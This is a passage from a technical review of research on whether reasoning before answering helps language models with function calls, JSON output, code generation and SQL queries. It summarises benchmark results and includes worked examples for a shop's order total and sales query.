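That is still below the 75.2% the model scored without reasoning. The same was true of 10 of the 13 models on IFEval, although the comparison isn't exact because the researchers tested the classifiers on only half the prompts. For short instructions like these, leaving out the chain of thought would usually have worked better than training a classifier to decide when to use one.

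### Reasoning before a function call

Choosing a function requires more judgement than leaving out commas, so reasoning might help more. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) tested this on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), each with a request and two to four functions. The model had to choose the right function and write the call in JSON, including its arguments. Qi let it reason up to a fixed number of tokens, stopped it there even mid-sentence, and then added a line asking for the JSON.

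The table gives the percentage of tasks with each outcome for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024.

| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Wrong function | Invented function | Wrong arguments | No readable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
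| 512 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 23.5 | 1.5 |

Without reasoning, the model's most common mistake was choosing the wrong function from the list. This mistake almost disappeared with 32 tokens of reasoning, enough for a sentence such as "Heron's formula gives the area of a triangle." The reasoning corrected the model's answers on 60 of the 200 tasks but made correct answers wrong on 20.

With 32 tokens of reasoning, wrong arguments became more common, but only because the model chose the right function more often. When it chose the right function, its arguments were correct 69% of the time without reasoning, 67% with 32 tokens and only 48% with 256. Brief reasoning therefore improved the choice of function but not the arguments. With 256 tokens, the model also chose the wrong function or invented one in 46% of all tasks.

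Almost all the JSON could be parsed at every reasoning length, but an output that names an invented function still violates a schema that lists the permitted names. The share of invalid outputs, including those with invented functions, fell from 6.0% without reasoning to 2.5% with 32 tokens of reasoning, then rose to 19.5% with 256.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern, with 40.5% correct without reasoning, 82.5% with 32 tokens and 18.0% with 256.

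### Naming the function first

Since brief reasoning mainly helped with the choice of function, Qi designed a template that starts with it. If the shop had a function for adding orders, the model's reasoning might be:

```text
Function: add_order
Key args: lines=[3 at 14.50, 2 at 9.00], discount_percent=10
```

The prompt ends with "Function:", so the model has to start with a function name. It then lists the main arguments, using at most about 30 tokens in total, and writes the call in JSON.

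The template scored 64.0% with the 1.5B model and 83.0% with the 7B model, about the same as 32 tokens of free reasoning. It eliminated wrong and invented functions from the final calls, so the remaining errors were in the arguments. The model can still write an invalid function name in the template, as the 7B model did in 1.5% of cases, so the template does not provide the structural guarantee that Qi describes. Free reasoning with a limit of 16 tokens scored higher, at 71.5% and 84.5%, but a developer would have to test several limits to find the best one.

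Qi also let the models reason freely and then restricted the function name in the JSON to those on the list. With 32 tokens of reasoning, this lowered the 7B model's score from 82.5% to 63.5%, even though the model always chose the right function. Qi argues that the software disturbed the arguments that followed by inserting the chosen name as fixed text. But a transformer processes the same tokens in the same way whether or not it generated them, so the inserted text must have differed from what the model would have written, perhaps in how it was divided into tokens. This looks like a fault in one implementation rather than a general weakness of constrained decoding.

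### Why accuracy collapsed at 256 tokens

Qi concludes that long reasoning itself misleads the Qwen models. An alternative explanation is that the instruction to write JSON was too far from the answer. Qi tested this on 100 tasks by repeating the instruction just before the answer. Accuracy with 32 tokens of reasoning rose from 63% to 75%, but with 256 tokens it fell from 22% to 15%, so distance can't explain why accuracy is so much lower with longer reasoning.

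More likely, the models finished reasoning but kept writing. Both Qwen models used every available token on all 200 tasks, even when the limit was 512. Choosing a function for the area of a triangle doesn't take 512 tokens, so much of that text was probably about something else. In 46% of tasks, the 7B model started writing the JSON within its first 32 tokens. Some of its final outputs turned into the opening of an unrelated prompt. After 256 tokens of reasoning about a weather request, the 1.5B model called `photosynthesis.process`.

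The result of restricting function names also counts against Qi's explanation. With the restriction and 256 tokens of reasoning, the 1.5B model never chose the wrong function, and its score rose from 25.0% to 58.0%. The model could apparently still identify the function the request needed.

Phi-3-mini, another small model from 2024, stopped on its own more often, finishing before the 256-token limit in 68% of tasks. Its accuracy was 29.5% without reasoning, 86.0% with 32 tokens of reasoning and 66.5% with up to 256. Longer reasoning still lowered accuracy, but much less when the model could end it. None of the three models has a trained thinking mode, and Qi acknowledges that models trained to reason may do best with far more than 32 tokens.

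### JSON validity under a reasoning prompt

Readable JSON hardly depended on the length of the reasoning in Qi's tests, where a separate call with its own limit of 256 tokens produced the JSON. The results can be very different when the reasoning and the record share one response. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, described household scenes to 13 models in eight languages. In one group of tasks, the model had to return a graph in JSON showing where the objects were. A simplified, invented example is:

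```json
{"nodes": ["mug", "plate", "cupboard"],
 "edges": [["mug", "cupboard", "containedIn"],
           ["plate", "cupboard", "containedIn"]]}
```

The models did each task with a direct prompt and with a prompt to think step by step before answering. The table gives the percentage of outputs that parsed as JSON and contained both lists. Pan and colleagues calculated the changes from the unrounded percentages.

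| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.4 | 7.3 | −63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 46.7 | −33.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 50.6 | −29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 82.8 | 60.4 | −22.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100.0 | 80.4 | −19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.3 | 64.6 | −18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 66.4 | −16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9 | 72.2 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 31.3 | −4.7 |
| Falcon3-10B | 72.2 | 68.5 | −3.7 |
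| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.9 | 80.3 | −0.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 58.8 | 61.5 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.0 | 63.1 | +5.2 |

Pan and colleagues argue that the reasoning leaves too few tokens for the JSON. If a response is limited to 1,000 tokens and the record takes 700, a model that uses 400 for reasoning will leave out the last 100 tokens of the record, including the closing brackets. This explanation is plausible, but they report neither the token limit nor how many responses reached it.

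Text around the JSON could also explain Mistral-7B's 7.3%, which is about what we'd expect if a strict parser rejected any output containing extra text. The other models scored between 31% and 80% with the reasoning prompt, so either the software could usually find the JSON within the text or the models often left out the visible reasoning. Pan and colleagues don't explain how they extracted the JSON.

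In English, the reasoning prompt raised Gemma-3-27B's score for the graphs themselves by 4.2 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 0.4, although the share of valid outputs across all languages fell by almost 20 points for both. An unreadable graph should score almost nothing, so most of the invalid outputs may have been in other languages. That would fit a token limit as the cause, because text in languages such as Thai and Arabic often takes more tokens. But it's also possible that the scoring program accepted outputs that the validity check rejected.

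The improvement in DeepSeek-V4-Flash is equally hard to explain. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model divides its available tokens differently, but they didn't test this. It also had more room to improve than most models, since 42% of its direct outputs were invalid.

These results are consistent with the finding that reasoning often helps with formatting. Planning can help a model get a format right, but the record must still fit within the token limit, and the software must be able to find it. Li and colleagues had the model mark the start of its answer, and Qi requested the JSON separately. A developer who sees validity fall after adding a reasoning prompt should first check for cut-off responses and text around the JSON. A higher token limit or a separate call may fix the problem.

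### Function calls with thinking on and off

Newer models with a thinking mode allow a better test than Qi's fixed cut-offs, because they learned during training to end their reasoning. Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, tested four Qwen3 models on BFCL with thinking off and on. The benchmark's live part uses requests and functions that users contributed. The table gives the percentage of correct calls.

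| Model | Live, off → on | Other tasks, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.9 → 57.7 | 62.3 → 76.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.0 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 84.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.6 → 86.7 | 91.9 → 94.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5 → 83.3 | 93.8 → 94.9 |

Thinking improved scores at every model size. The live scores are less precise than they look, because they give equal weight to four categories, two of which have only 16 and 24 tasks. In the category that Qi used, Qwen3-4B scored 97.5% with thinking, whereas the best result in Qi's main tests was 86.0%. Qwen3 is a newer model family, so thinking may not explain the difference, but it did not make the score collapse.

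Reasoning can also improve a function call's arguments if it takes place inside the call. *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (2026) describes a method that adds a reasoning field to each function. The method made the arguments more accurate, particularly for complex functions with many parameters.

Thinking made models select tools less accurately when they had to search for suitable ones instead of choosing from a short list. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model selects unnecessary tools or misses necessary ones. Turning thinking on lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.461 to 0.268 for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. One suggested reason is that the extra reasoning introduced ideas that weren't in the request, which led the search away from what the user needed.

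On very simple tasks, there may be nothing for thinking to improve. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tests on individual characters, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B.

Thinking also affects whether a model calls a function at all. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, found that thinking reduced unnecessary calls but made models more likely to omit necessary ones. They could predict these mistakes from the model's internal activity. The predictions worked best with activity from the end of the prompt when the model didn't think first, and from the end of the reasoning when it did, which suggests that the reasoning can change the decision.

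*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes how a model can omit a necessary tool call when reasoning. In some cases, the model made a mistake in a calculation in its reasoning and never called the code tool, which it used correctly with thinking turned off. In others, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible before trying to retrieve it.

The Qwen and Gemma comparisons cover only open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently. For the shop, the risk is that a model adds up an order itself instead of calling the function provided for that. If every order needs the function, the developer can require at least one call in the schema so the model can't skip it.

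## Does reasoning first produce better code?

Code has to follow a strict syntax, but the hardest part is usually working out what the program should do. Writing out the steps first might therefore help, although Kurtulush's HumanEval scores were inconclusive. Later studies suggest that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is and which model writes the steps.

### Three ways to reason about one function

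Suppose the shop needs a Python function that adds up an order, skipping cancelled lines and taking 10% off if the rest comes to more than 50. If the prompt only adds "think step by step", without specifying what the reasoning should cover, the model may do little more than restate the request.

Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025), in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, a survey, divide more specific prompts into two groups. Some ask for a plan in ordinary language, and others ask for steps that follow the structure of a program. Self-Planning, a method of the first kind, shows the model a few problems with plans and has it write a plan for the new problem before the code:

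```text
1. Add up quantity × price for the lines that are not cancelled.
2. If the sum is over 50, take off 10%.
3. Return the result.
```

Structured CoT is a method of the second kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, started from the fact that any program can be built from three structures. A sequence runs steps one after another, a branch chooses between steps, and a loop repeats them. Their prompt tells the model to use these structures and to begin with the function's input and output:

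```text
Input: lines: list of (quantity, price, cancelled)
Output: total: number
1: set total to 0
2: for each line in lines:
3:     if the line is not cancelled:
4:         add quantity × price to total
5: if total is over 50:
6:     take 10% off total
7: return total
```

The code follows almost line by line:

```python
def order_total(lines):
    total = 0
    for quantity, price, cancelled in lines:
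        if not cancelled:
            total += quantity * price
    if total > 50:
        total *= 0.9
    return total
```

The indentation in the structured version shows that the discount comes after the loop. If the model put the discount inside the loop, the function would still return 55.35 for the shop's order, because the sum passes 50 only at the second of the order's two lines. If the order had a third line, the customer would get the discount twice.

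Li and colleagues used one call to produce the structured steps and a second to produce the code, with a warning that the steps might contain errors. They tested ChatGPT and Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, both now long out of date. An ordinary chain of thought raised ChatGPT's pass@1 on HumanEval by only 0.82 points. Structured CoT scored up to 13.8% higher than the ordinary chain, in relative terms, but some of that gain may come from the second call and its warning rather than from the structure.

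### Steps written by another model

Jin and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in December 2025, testing six models on six Python benchmarks under five conditions: direct generation, the bare instruction "Let's think step by step", a plan, structured CoT, and long reasoning with self-correction.

The tested models wrote their own reasoning only when given the bare instruction. GPT-5-Mini wrote the plans and structured steps, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long reasoning, so those three conditions measure the effect of help from another model.

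The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over the six models. MBPP has entry-level problems, MHPP has mostly hard ones, and BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use many software libraries. OpenEval and CodeHarmony have more short programming problems.

| Benchmark | Direct | Bare instruction | Plan | Structured CoT | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 86.3 | 83.9 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
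| CodeHarmony | 67.3 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 65.3 | 64.2 |
| MBPP | 56.6 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| OpenEval | 47.6 | 46.2 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| MHPP | 39.0 | 40.1 | 56.9 | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 26.1 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 22.5 | 30.9 |
| Average | 53.8 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

Jin and colleagues report average gains of roughly 5 to 12% from the supplied steps. They may mean percentage points, since they use the percent sign that way elsewhere, but their results give average gains of 3.9 points for plans, 2.8 for structured CoT and 4.7 for long reasoning. In relative terms, the gains are 5% to 9%, still short of 12%. For two of the models, their table also swaps the averages for direct generation and the bare instruction.

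Most of the benefit comes from MHPP. Without it, the gains shrink to 1.1 points for plans, 0.1 for structured CoT and 2.7 for long reasoning. The MHPP gain may be somewhat inflated, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored only 8.6% on it with direct generation. The same model scored 26.2% on MHPP without reasoning in a separate study by Liu, Song and colleagues, so something other than programming ability probably lowered the 8.6% score.

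Reasoning first doesn't always help with hard problems. BigCodeBench had the lowest scores of all the benchmarks, but plans barely raised them and structured CoT lowered the average by 3.6 points. This may be because choosing the right library function depends more on knowledge than on a long series of steps. The scores are also less precise than they appear. Jin and colleagues describe the full benchmark of about 1,140 tasks, but every score is consistent with a set of 148, where a single task is worth 0.7 points.

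### Which models gained from the help

The next table shows each model's average with direct generation and the change in points under the other conditions.

| Model | Direct | Bare instruction | Plan | Structured CoT | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.6 | +1.1 | +6.2 | +6.3 | +9.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.7 | +0.7 | +9.5 | +9.3 | +12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8 | −1.7 | +1.7 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
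| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9 | −4.6 | +3.1 | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | −0.7 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0 | −5.7 | +1.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The two weakest models gained by far the most. With DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 95.7% of HumanEval, the same share as GPT-5 solved directly. R1's reasoning was 2,000 to 7,000 tokens long, and reasoning of that length often contains a draft of the finished function, so GPT-3.5 may sometimes have done little more than copy it. The plans and structured steps were nearly as useful and about a tenth as long.

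Jin and colleagues conclude that the bare instruction often makes code worse, but this rests mainly on the two Qwen3 models. Under that instruction, both models score exactly 85.98% on HumanEval and 14.19% on BigCodeBench, although one has 16 times as many parameters as the other. Identical scores on both benchmarks suggest a copying error rather than a coincidence. Across the other four models, the bare instruction lowered the average score by just 0.2 points.

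Which model wrote the steps mattered more than how they were laid out. In another test, a fine-tuned 7B model wrote structured steps using the same template as GPT-5-Mini. Averaged over 12 programming languages, the tested models scored 71.4% with no steps, about 69% with the small model's steps and 76.6% with GPT-5-Mini's.

Sound reasoning steps don't guarantee working code either. Jin and colleagues examined 174 cases in which a larger and a smaller model received the same kind of prompt and only one of them succeeded. In 21% of these cases, the reasoning was sound but the code did not implement it. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's reasoning included simplifying fractions with Python's `math.gcd`, but its code called the function without importing `math`.

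### Other programming languages

The test in 12 languages used translated HumanEval problems. The average score rose from 71.4% to 71.9% with the bare instruction, to 77.5% with plans, and to 78.5% with long reasoning. GPT-5, however, scored lower with each kind of supplied help (83.3% to 84.1%) than it did answering directly (85.5%).

Jin and colleagues argue that plans help more in statically typed languages, such as Java and Swift, where the type of each variable is fixed before the program runs. They report gains of 7.0 points for these languages and 4.5 for dynamically typed ones, such as Python and Ruby. Their tables show gains of 6.8 and 5.3, which reduces the difference from 2.5 points to 1.5.

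The gains also varied far more within each group than between the groups. Among statically typed languages, plans raised the average by 11.7 points in Swift and lowered it by 2.9 in Go. Among dynamically typed ones, they added 11.9 points in Ruby and 1.7 in Python. The type system seems to have little to do with how much a plan helps.

### When the model writes its own steps

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, put "Think step by step" in a comment before each HumanEval problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's score fell from 64.6% to 49.4%. The 7B version's score hardly changed (84.1% to 83.5%), and the 14B version's rose from 84.1% to 86.6%, which was not a significant gain.

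As in Kurtulush's test, an output cap complicates the result. Ghoshal and colleagues limited outputs to 512 tokens. The instruction raised the share of the smallest model's outputs that reached this limit from 1.2% to 9.1%, and all of those outputs failed. But truncation was not the only problem, because accuracy also fell by more than 10 points among the complete outputs.

In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a format closer to structured CoT, in which the model wrote a section of pseudocode before the code. They compared this with writing only code, using all 210 problems in MHPP and 298 from BigCodeBench. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with the less random of two sampling settings for the open-weight models.

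| Model | Benchmark | Code only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | MHPP | 17.1 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | MHPP | 25.2 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | BigCodeBench | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MHPP | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | MHPP | 21.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | BigCodeBench | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | MHPP | 55.2 | 49.0 |

Models that wrote their own steps gained little or lost accuracy, even on hard problems. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found gains of about 16 points on MHPP when GPT-5-Mini supplied structured steps. The formats weren't identical, but the difference suggests that most of those gains came from GPT-5-Mini's ability to solve the problems.

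When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote pseudocode first, the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 36.2% to 43.8%. Writing pseudocode may lead the model to try more varied approaches, which helps a developer who can run tests and keep the program that passes.

Over all their comparisons, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two prompts (p = 0.705). They nevertheless say they reject the hypothesis of no difference, because the effect varied between models and benchmarks. This variation could reflect real differences between models, but their test does not show that it does.

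### How small changes of wording redirect the code

Liu and colleagues then altered the task descriptions in seven ways without changing their meaning. They capitalized letters at random, swapped letters, replaced letters, added synonyms, substituted synonyms, changed word endings, and translated the text into another language and back. The function's name and inputs stayed the same, so the original tests still worked.

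One MHPP problem gives the start time and length of each of several jobs. The function must return the order in which to run them, always choosing the shortest waiting job. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's plan for the original description put every job in a queue sorted by length. Its plan for the same description with some letters capitalized tracked the current time and chose only among jobs that had already arrived.

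The second plan is better, since a job can't run before it arrives. But neither program works as Liu and colleagues print it. The first ignores the start times, and the second never stops because it never removes finished jobs from its list. The example shows that a trivial change can alter both the reasoning and the code, and that the effect isn't always for the worse.

Reasoning did not make the models steadier overall. Liu and colleagues measured how far each kind of change moved the score, as a percentage of the original score, and the average was about 13% both with and without pseudocode. Code-only prompts were most sensitive to substituted synonyms, which moved scores by 16%. With pseudocode, different word endings had the largest effect, at 22%, while translation into another language and back moved scores by only 6%. These figures count improvements as well as losses, so a large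 movement does not necessarily mean a lower score.

Changing the instructions had a similar effect. In one prompt, Liu and colleagues warned the model that the description might contain typos or unusual wording, though it contained neither. The warning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code-only score on MHPP from 26.2% to 32.4%, more than four times the gain from pseudocode. With the warning, pseudocode lowered the score slightly, to 31.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps less when the instructions are more explicit. But the warning gave no information about what the function should do, so a simpler explanation is that small models' scores can move by several points because of factors unrelated to reasoning.

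### What a thinking mode adds, and what it costs

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, ran Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off on 866 Python tasks, five times in each setting. In HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, the model had to write a function and then a harder one that uses it. BugsInPy has real bugs from open-source projects, and the model had to fix each one with a single patch, without running the code.

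| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Median thinking tokens | Runs with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1 | 76.5 | 3,318 | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1 | 69.5 | 2,221 | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 3.5 | 7.9 | 3,469 | 4 of 5 |

If the median is typical, each extra problem solved took about 60,000 thinking tokens on HumanEval Pro and about 160,000 on MBPP Pro, and each extra bug fixed took about 80,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a failure matters. For a bug that would take a programmer an hour, 80,000 tokens from a 32B model is little compared with the time saved, but with a success rate of 7.9%, somebody still has to check every patch.

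Huang and colleagues also labelled what four models were doing in 104 pieces of reasoning. When the models wrote new code, 43% of the segments involved choosing an approach and 34% involved checking it. When they fixed bugs, 46% involved looking for the fault and only 5% involved checking the repair. When code is already broken, reasoning before writing the fix is therefore partly a search for information, which a plan written in advance can't replace.

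Some of the thinking is redundant. In one case, Qwen3-32B used 7,430 thinking tokens on a correct 12-line solution, and the complete function appeared 211 tokens before the end of the reasoning. To see how much thinking was necessary, Huang and colleagues cut stored reasoning short and had Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, write a solution from what remained. Keeping only the first half caused no statistically significant loss on any benchmark.

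The second half of the reasoning may still have helped. On HumanEval Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 76.8% with its full reasoning, 74.2% with the first half and 72.0% with the first quarter. It scored 71.1% without thinking in the main runs, so the first half kept only about half of the gain. With 164 problems and a strict correction for running 180 tests, the study could easily have missed a loss of this size. On BugsInPy, the same model scored 7.7% with either the full reasoning or the first half.

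### Contest problems and simple functions

The gains from reasoning first are much larger on contest problems. In November 2026, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang compared seven open-weight models with thinking on and off (*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, 2026). Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's pass@1 by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 points on CodeContests, which both use programming competition problems. Neither setting was consistently better on BigCodeBench or on EvalPlus, which adds stricter tests to HumanEval and MBPP.

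Thinking also helped the Qwen3 models predict what short functions would return, or which inputs would produce a given result. Their scores on these tasks were 34 points higher on average with thinking. The tasks require the model to work through the program's steps itself instead of having a computer run them.

The main risk is that the model runs out of tokens while still reasoning. Twist and colleagues limited each response to 32,000 tokens for reasoning and code together. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half the responses reached this limit before writing any code. About 94% of these failures contained a loop in which the model repeated the same text. The researchers always took the most probable next token, and they acknowledge that other settings might change how often loops occur.

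Smaller models ran out of tokens more often. Qwen3-32B almost never did so on EvalPlus or BigCodeBench, whereas OpenReason-7B did on 27.7% of EvalPlus problems. Forcing the model to stop thinking at a fixed point and write the code often helped. For CodeReason-7B, a suitable limit raised average accuracy by almost 20 points. Twist and colleagues picked the best limit after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably gain less.

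### Learning to reason before or after coding

Models usually learn to reason from examples in which the reasoning comes first. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) created training data that kept the reasoning separate from the code, so they could train models on either order. Models trained to write the code first and then explain it did better, by a relative 9.86%. A gain of that size would take a model from solving 50% of problems to solving about 55%.

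An explanation written after the code cannot improve it, so the benefit must come from training. Learning to explain programs may have taught the models something about how code works, which helped them write new programs directly.

The result does not imply that thinking modes should put the reasoning last. The study fine-tuned models on written examples, which teaches a model to imitate the reasoning whether or not it leads to better code. Imitation alone might teach a model to write plausible plans but not to use them. Qwen3's training also included reinforcement learning, which can reward reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

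### Adding an instruction to a model that already thinks

GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano already reason before they reply, and asking them to also write out steps did not help in these tests. The bare instruction lowered GPT-5's average by 0.7 points in Jin and colleagues' Python tests and raised it by 0.6 across the 12 languages. Pseudocode lowered GPT-5-mini's MHPP score by 6.2 points and GPT-5-nano's by 4.3.

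Twist and colleagues gave extra instructions to open-weight models with thinking turned on. One was Plan-and-Solve, which asks the model to make a plan and follow it. It did not consistently improve accuracy or reliably stop models from running out of tokens.

Asking models to think less had just as unpredictable an effect. A prompt to consider only the inputs, outputs, edge cases and design cut the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that ran out of tokens from 21.4% to 3.6%, with little change in accuracy. The same prompt and a general request for brevity lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, although that model had rarely run out of tokens without them.

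For a model with a thinking mode, there is little reason to add "think step by step" or ask for a plan before the code. Whether thinking is on matters much more. It is worth turning on for problems that need a new algorithm, for tracing what a program does and probably for finding bugs, but a function as simple as the shop's order total seldom needs it. A plan from a stronger model can still help a weak one with a hard problem, but if the stronger model is available, it could usually write the code itself.

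## Does it help with database queries, system models and other specialised artefacts?

For ordinary Python, reasoning first helps mainly on hard problems. Database queries and formal models add another difficulty, because the language model may have had little training on the languages they use and none on a company's private tables. In tests so far, reasoning brought small gains for queries and somewhat larger ones for constraint models. It brought little benefit or some harm for system models and clinical text, but those results are harder to interpret.

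### One question, clause by clause

SQL is the standard language for querying databases made of linked tables. Suppose the shop keeps its orders in four of them:

| Table | Columns |
|---|---|
| customers | id, name |
| orders | id, customer_id, order_date |
| order_lines | order_id, product_id, quantity, unit_price |
| products | id, name, price |

The manager asks how much each customer ordered in March 2026, before discounts. A query starts with SELECT, which lists what to return, and gives the tables only afterwards, in FROM. A model that answers directly therefore has to pick the columns before it has written down how the tables connect. If it reasons first, it can work out the columns and then the tables:

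```text
SELECT: the customer's name and the sum of quantity × unit_price.
WHERE: order_date is in March 2026.
GROUP BY: one row per customer.
FROM: the name is in customers, the date is in orders, and quantity
and unit_price are in order_lines. Nothing links customers directly
to order_lines, so the query has to go through orders.
```

The last step finds the right join, and the query follows from it:

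```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(l.quantity * l.unit_price) AS amount
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.id
JOIN order_lines AS l ON l.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.order_date >= '2026-03-01' AND o.order_date < '2026-04-01'
GROUP BY c.id, c.name;
```

If Ruth's only order that month was 3 boxes at 14.50 and 2 at 9.00, her row shows 61.50.

Now suppose the reasoning starts with "First, find the price of each product." The obvious place to look is the products table, so the model adds it to the query:

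```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(l.quantity * p.price) AS amount
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.id
JOIN order_lines AS l ON l.order_id = o.id
JOIN products AS p ON p.id = l.product_id
WHERE o.order_date >= '2026-03-01' AND o.order_date < '2026-04-01'
GROUP BY c.id, c.name;
```

But the products table holds today's prices, and the shop has since raised the price of the more expensive box to 16.00. Ruth's row now shows 66.00, which is what her March order would cost today. The query is valid, since every join is correct and the database reports no error, but it doesn't fit the question.

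*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Style Prompting for Text-to-SQL* (2023) found that detailed reasoning steps and intermediate queries were prone to errors, which then spread. It recommended breaking the question into smaller questions in ordinary language, which a user can also check. The models of that time are long out of date, but the way errors spread doesn't depend on the model.

### Direct, reasoned and automatic queries

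Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison for SQL in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*. They trained three versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model: one that always writes the query directly, one that always reasons first, and one that chooses between the two.

To build the training data for the automatic version, the researchers had the original model try each question 16 times directly and 16 times with reasoning. If all 16 direct attempts were correct, the new model learned to answer that question directly. If any failed, it learned from a correct reasoned answer, and they dropped questions that the original model never solved with reasoning.

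The models were tested on 1,034 questions from Spider and 1,534 from BIRD, a harder benchmark with more realistic questions. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result, both for a single answer and for a vote, in which the software runs eight queries and picks the most common result.

| Version | Spider, single | Spider, vote | BIRD, single | BIRD, vote | Tokens per answer (Spider / BIRD) |
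|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 83.8 | 84.2 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 35 / 64 |
| Reasoning | 84.6 | 87.1 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 236 / 321 |
| Automatic | 85.3 | 86.7 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 187 / 275 |

For a single answer, reasoning made no difference on BIRD and added less than a point on Spider, while using five to seven times as many tokens. It helped more with voting, probably because reasoned attempts differ more from one another and so are less likely to repeat the same mistake. But on BIRD, voting over eight reasoned answers used about 40 times as many tokens as one direct answer, for a gain of 2.9 points.

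The automatic version matched or slightly beat the others in most columns. It reasoned more often on harder questions, but still reasoned on most questions overall. The token counts imply that it reasoned on about three-quarters of Spider questions, assuming its reasoned answers were as long as those of the version that always reasons. It may have reasoned this often because a training question was marked as needing reasoning if even one of 16 direct attempts failed. Asking the untrained model to choose worked less well because it reasoned too rarely.

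Jang and colleagues then added a second stage of training that taught the models to prefer one response over another. The automatic version improved to 86.2% on Spider and 58.2% on BIRD, while the version that always reasons fell to 69.1% and 54.0%. Voting brought the latter back up to 83.3% on Spider, so it could still find the right query much of the time. The researchers don't report how many queries ran without errors, so it's unclear whether the failed queries couldn't run or returned the wrong results.

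Other evidence suggests that validity is seldom the problem in SQL. *SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) splits the task among several model calls, one of which writes a plan before another writes the query. With Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4o-mini, 95% to 99% of the queries had valid syntax. Most failures were queries that ran but answered a different question, like the one with today's prices.

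Removing the plan lowered Claude 3 Opus from 95 correct answers to 90 and GPT-5 from 89 to 88. The test had only 100 questions, so both changes could be due to chance. The system also compares each result with the reference answer and tries again if they differ, which is impossible in real use because there is no reference answer. The scores are therefore too high, and the retries may have hidden part of the plan's benefit.

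### Correct queries with unreliable reasoning

A model can write a correct query after unsound reasoning. To create training examples in *VCoT-SQL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a model each question with its correct query and asked for the reasoning that leads from one to the other. They found that sometimes the final query was right but the steps were unreliable or unsupported, and some of the reasoning mentioned the "Gold SQL", the correct query it was supposed to derive.

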